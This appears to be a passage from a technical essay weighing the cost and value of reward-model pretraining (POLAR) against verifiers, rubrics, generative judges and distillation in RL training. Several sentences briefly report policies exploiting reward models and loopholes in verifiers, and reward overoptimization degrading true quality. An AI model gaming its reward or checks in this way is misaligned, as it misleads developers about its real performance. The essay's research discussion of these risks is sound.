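| Reinforcement learning, policy with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 1,500 | $3,100 |
| Reinforcement learning, policy with 32 billion parameters | 4,600 | $9,200 |

The fine-tuning row leaves out the labels, which cost far more than the computation. If a person takes two minutes to rank three answers and earns $30 an hour, 150,000 rankings take 5,000 hours and cost $150,000. By this rough estimate, the labels cost about half as much as the reward pretraining.

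Reward pretraining took about as much compute as 100 of the smaller policy runs, so a university group would find it hard to justify. It would be easier to justify for the developer of a leading model, who already uses far more compute to pretrain the language model. Lambert puts all of the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, at 140,000 H800 GPU-hours. That is slightly less than POLAR-7B's reward pretraining, but DeepSeek had already used 2.66 million GPU-hours to pretrain the language model.

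A run with ten times the compute would be expensive. It would take 1.6 million GPU-hours, and the text would add to the cost. The pretraining loss is predicted to fall by about 8%, but the gain for the policy is unknown.

### Other ways to spend the money

The total compute used for POLAR-7B, including what was used to generate text, could have pretrained a 17-billion-parameter language model on the same 4.0 trillion tokens. No one has compared POLAR-7B with a conventional 17-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same labels and references. In the nearest comparison, training with POLAR-1.8B produced a better policy than training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that had no reward pretraining, which favors reward pretraining at small scale.

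Developers can usually download a larger starting model instead of training one, but it uses more compute each time it scores an answer. With inputs of 1,250 tokens, a 72-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ more operations per score than a 7-billion-parameter one. It would have to score about 1.5 billion answers, enough to train 1,200 policies at 1.25 million answers each, before the extra compute equaled what POLAR-7B used for reward pretraining and for generating the text. Reward pretraining is therefore hard to justify as a way to save compute on scoring. It has to produce better rewards than a large downloadable model can. POLAR-7B did train better policies than the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, though it used different labels and had the help of references.

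Machine labels are another option. At the price Fan and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o, $500,000 would buy about 75 million preference pairs. Results from Skywork-Reward-V2 suggest that selecting pairs carefully would matter more than how many there are.

A developer could also pay experts to write tasks with built-in scoring. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) tested five such datasets one at a time on an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. Training on the software engineering tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of real programming work, from 86.9% to 92.1%. This approach improves the policy without a preference-trained reward model, but only on the kinds of work the tasks cover.

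### How developers divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

The more compute a developer uses for reinforcement learning, the more a bad reward can waste. Few figures on this compute are public, but Lambert compares three models in GPU-hours.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 5% |
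| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | 0.11 million (estimated) | 0.44 million | 4 times (estimated) |

The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is uncertain because its developer, Thinking Machines, did not publish the number of GPUs used for pretraining. GPU-hours also exaggerate reinforcement learning's share of compute in all three cases, because much of the reinforcement learning time goes into generating answers, which uses fewer operations per hour than pretraining.

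Not every recent model follows this trend. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence whose compute still went mostly to pretraining. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 24 billion of them for each token. Its later training took 13.3 days, with 4.7 for reinforcement learning and the rest for supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens took 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations by the $6ND$ rule, 14 times as many as POLAR-7B's reward pretraining.

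These figures show how developers divide their budgets, which may not be the best division. They cover whole training runs and don't list the cost of making a reward model separately.

### A scaling law from chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for the best way to divide a training budget in a setting small enough to test many divisions. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written entirely in chess moves, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model played every move of the solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

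They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and fitted the formula

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles that the model solves on a single attempt, and $L$ is its loss after pretraining. $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. The function $f$ gives the value of $R$ at $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The function $g$ gives the increase in $R$ from each tenfold increase in $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$, and it depends on the number of parameters $N$ and pretraining tokens $T$. For example, if $f$ is 0.40 and $g$ is 0.05, the model solves 40% of the puzzles at the reference amount and 35% with a tenth of that compute.

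More pretraining helped in two ways. Models with a lower pretraining loss achieved better results after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.99 between loss and result. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Model size had a weaker effect on how fast they improved.

Shen and colleagues combined this formula with one for pretraining loss and searched for the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning at each total budget. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20%, when the best model size was 50 million parameters, to 28%, when it was 680 million. With very little compute, it was better to use nearly all of it for pretraining, since reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak starting model.

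Reinforcement learning helped less when a model could make many attempts. For all but the smallest model, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

This is good evidence about how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact in chess, but it is little direct evidence about reward models. The reward was exact, so there was no overoptimization and no reason to use compute on a better reward. With a learned reward model, true quality can fall as training continues, whereas in the formula the result rises steadily with $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$. The compute budgets were also small. The largest in the search was 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of what POLAR-7B's reward pretraining used.

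Shen and colleagues tested 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model on math problems. They found the same general pattern but did not work out the best split. A large developer therefore can't use the 28% figure as a guide, and the figure doesn't show that the much higher shares in Lambert's table are wrong.

Larger experiments support the conclusion that the starting model matters. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) discusses one in which a large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. It also points out that scaling laws for reinforcement learning mainly help developers choose a training method for a given starting model, and not yet the model itself. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that the reward leveled off quickly in reinforcement learning on Qwen models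 with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

### Rewards in recent open models

Developers of open models now rely heavily on verifiers. The largest K2-Horizon model combines the parameters of five expert policies, each trained separately with a verifier scoring its results. The experts covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions the model can't answer. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA calls training with verifiable rewards the primary stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes last, to improve the quality of interactions.

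For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model for this kind of feedback. It used reinforcement learning to turn a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters into a judge, training on public preference data and synthetic safety examples. During training, the judge's accuracy rose steadily on two public benchmarks and an internal test. NVIDIA chose a generative model because earlier work had found that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of a policy exploiting the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same method and the same Qwen3 model, and its judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt.

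*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models. Rules and test cases score easily verified tasks. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model, judging answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Reinforcement learning jointly improves the policy's judging and answering. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small, diverse set of human labels, but its description of the method gives no figures.

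Both DeepSeek and NVIDIA also use a training signal that needs no reward model. They train more than ten specialist policies and then teach a single student to imitate them on text the student itself has written. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the signal for each token $y_t$, given the text $s_t$ before it, is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the specialist and $\pi$ is the student. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely.

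Distillation directly calculates how an answer's probability differs between a target policy and the one in training, which POLAR tries to estimate. It requires access to the target's probabilities, while POLAR needs only examples of the target's text. A developer that has trained its own specialists has that access and doesn't need POLAR to copy them. But the specialists must first learn from some other reward, so distillation still depends on a good reward at an earlier stage.

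The Nemotron 3 Ultra developers also used a generative reward model before reinforcement learning began. They used it to pick the best of several answers to each chat prompt, then trained the policy on the selected answers with supervised fine-tuning.

### The case for reward pretraining

Many valuable tasks have no verifier and few labels. Reward pretraining needs no labels and can use as much text as language models can generate. POLAR's gains from this pretraining were mainly on tasks with no verifier and few labels.

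Reward pretraining could take little compute compared with the reinforcement learning that depends on it. POLAR-7B's reward pretraining took about 2% as many GPU-hours as Beam's reinforcement learning, even though it ran on slower GPUs. If a reward model guided only a tenth of such a run, its pretraining would still take less than a quarter as many GPU-hours as the training it guided, and the developer could use the same reward model for later policies. Dou and colleagues used one reward model for four policies, and NVIDIA has reused its recipe for a generative judge.

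Generating this much text is also less unusual than it was. The K2-Horizon developers produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for ordinary pretraining, nearly three times as many as POLAR-7B's models wrote. A developer with that much text might be able to reuse some of it to train a reward model, if they had recorded which model wrote each piece and several models had continued the same openings.

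Skeptics can reply that a small share of a huge budget is still wasted if something cheaper works as well. NVIDIA and DeepSeek train ordinary language models as judges using modest amounts of preference data, and these judges can reason about an answer before scoring it. Nobody has shown that POLAR trains better policies than current judges of this kind.

The shortage of labels is also less severe than it was in 2022. Language models can label pairs cheaply, and rubrics can replace many of the labels. Machine labels pass on the preferences of the model that produced them, but reward pretraining with POLAR has the same problem, because GPT-4o and other language models write its reference answers.

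### The case against it

The main objection is that an ordinary language model already has most of the knowledge a reward model needs. DeepSeek-V4 relies on this most heavily by using the policy as its own judge, so any improvement in the policy's reasoning can also improve its judgment. Money spent on a better language model can then improve both the policy and the judge, while money spent on POLAR's pretraining improves only the reward model.

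Supporters of reward pretraining have two good answers. POLAR trained a better policy at both sizes than the same model without reward pretraining, so the pretraining added something. A policy that judges itself may also miss its own mistakes, because the flaw that led it to write a bad argument may also lead it to score that argument highly.

Verifiers are the other main alternative, and developers are extending them to open-ended writing. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* uses a language model to extract checkable points of content and style from a reference answer, and discards prompts whose references score too low on both. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) needs no reference answers. It uses the prompt alone to prepare a rubric and small programs that check firm requirements such as a word limit. It then scores every answer to that prompt with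 them, without human preference labels or a separately trained reward model.

Such checks still leave a need for judgment. The same method scores overall quality separately, because a story can meet every requirement and still be dull. Verifiers can also be wrong, and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* warns that policies exploit loopholes in them too. Still, each task that moves to a verifier or a rubric leaves less training that a pretrained reward model could improve.

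A fixed reward model may also become less accurate as the policy's answers drift from those the reward model was trained on. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider retraining the whole reward model every round to take too much compute. They instead feed the policy's internal states into a small added module and update only that module and the score head. Policies trained this way won 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points more of their AlpacaEval 2 comparisons than policies trained with standard reinforcement learning.

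One method can adapt a reward model to a changing policy without new labels by treating the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest as a preference pair. Because the method uses no outside information, it can't correct the reward model's mistaken preferences.

When a reward model goes stale, a developer may be able to keep the pretraining and repeat only the fine-tuning on new rankings, which takes 8 GPU-hours a round for POLAR. This works if what POLAR learns in pretraining about comparing answers stays useful for longer than its fine-tuning does. But the pretraining data ages too. POLAR's pool contains models from December 2023 to mid-2025, and each continuation has at most 4,096 tokens, while the policy in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* wrote up to 64,000 tokens per attempt during reinforcement learning. The difference in length matters less if the reward model reads only a short final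 answer, but it would be a serious gap for judging long pieces of work.

POLAR's pretrained weights are public, so most developers can test reward pretraining without paying for it themselves. A developer can fine-tune POLAR and an ordinary language model as reward models on the same labels, then train a small policy with each. This would take about 3,100 GPU-hours, or $6,000 at the assumed price, which is 2% of what the reward pretraining cost. Only a developer that found a clear gain from POLAR on its own tasks would have reason to pay for a larger run.
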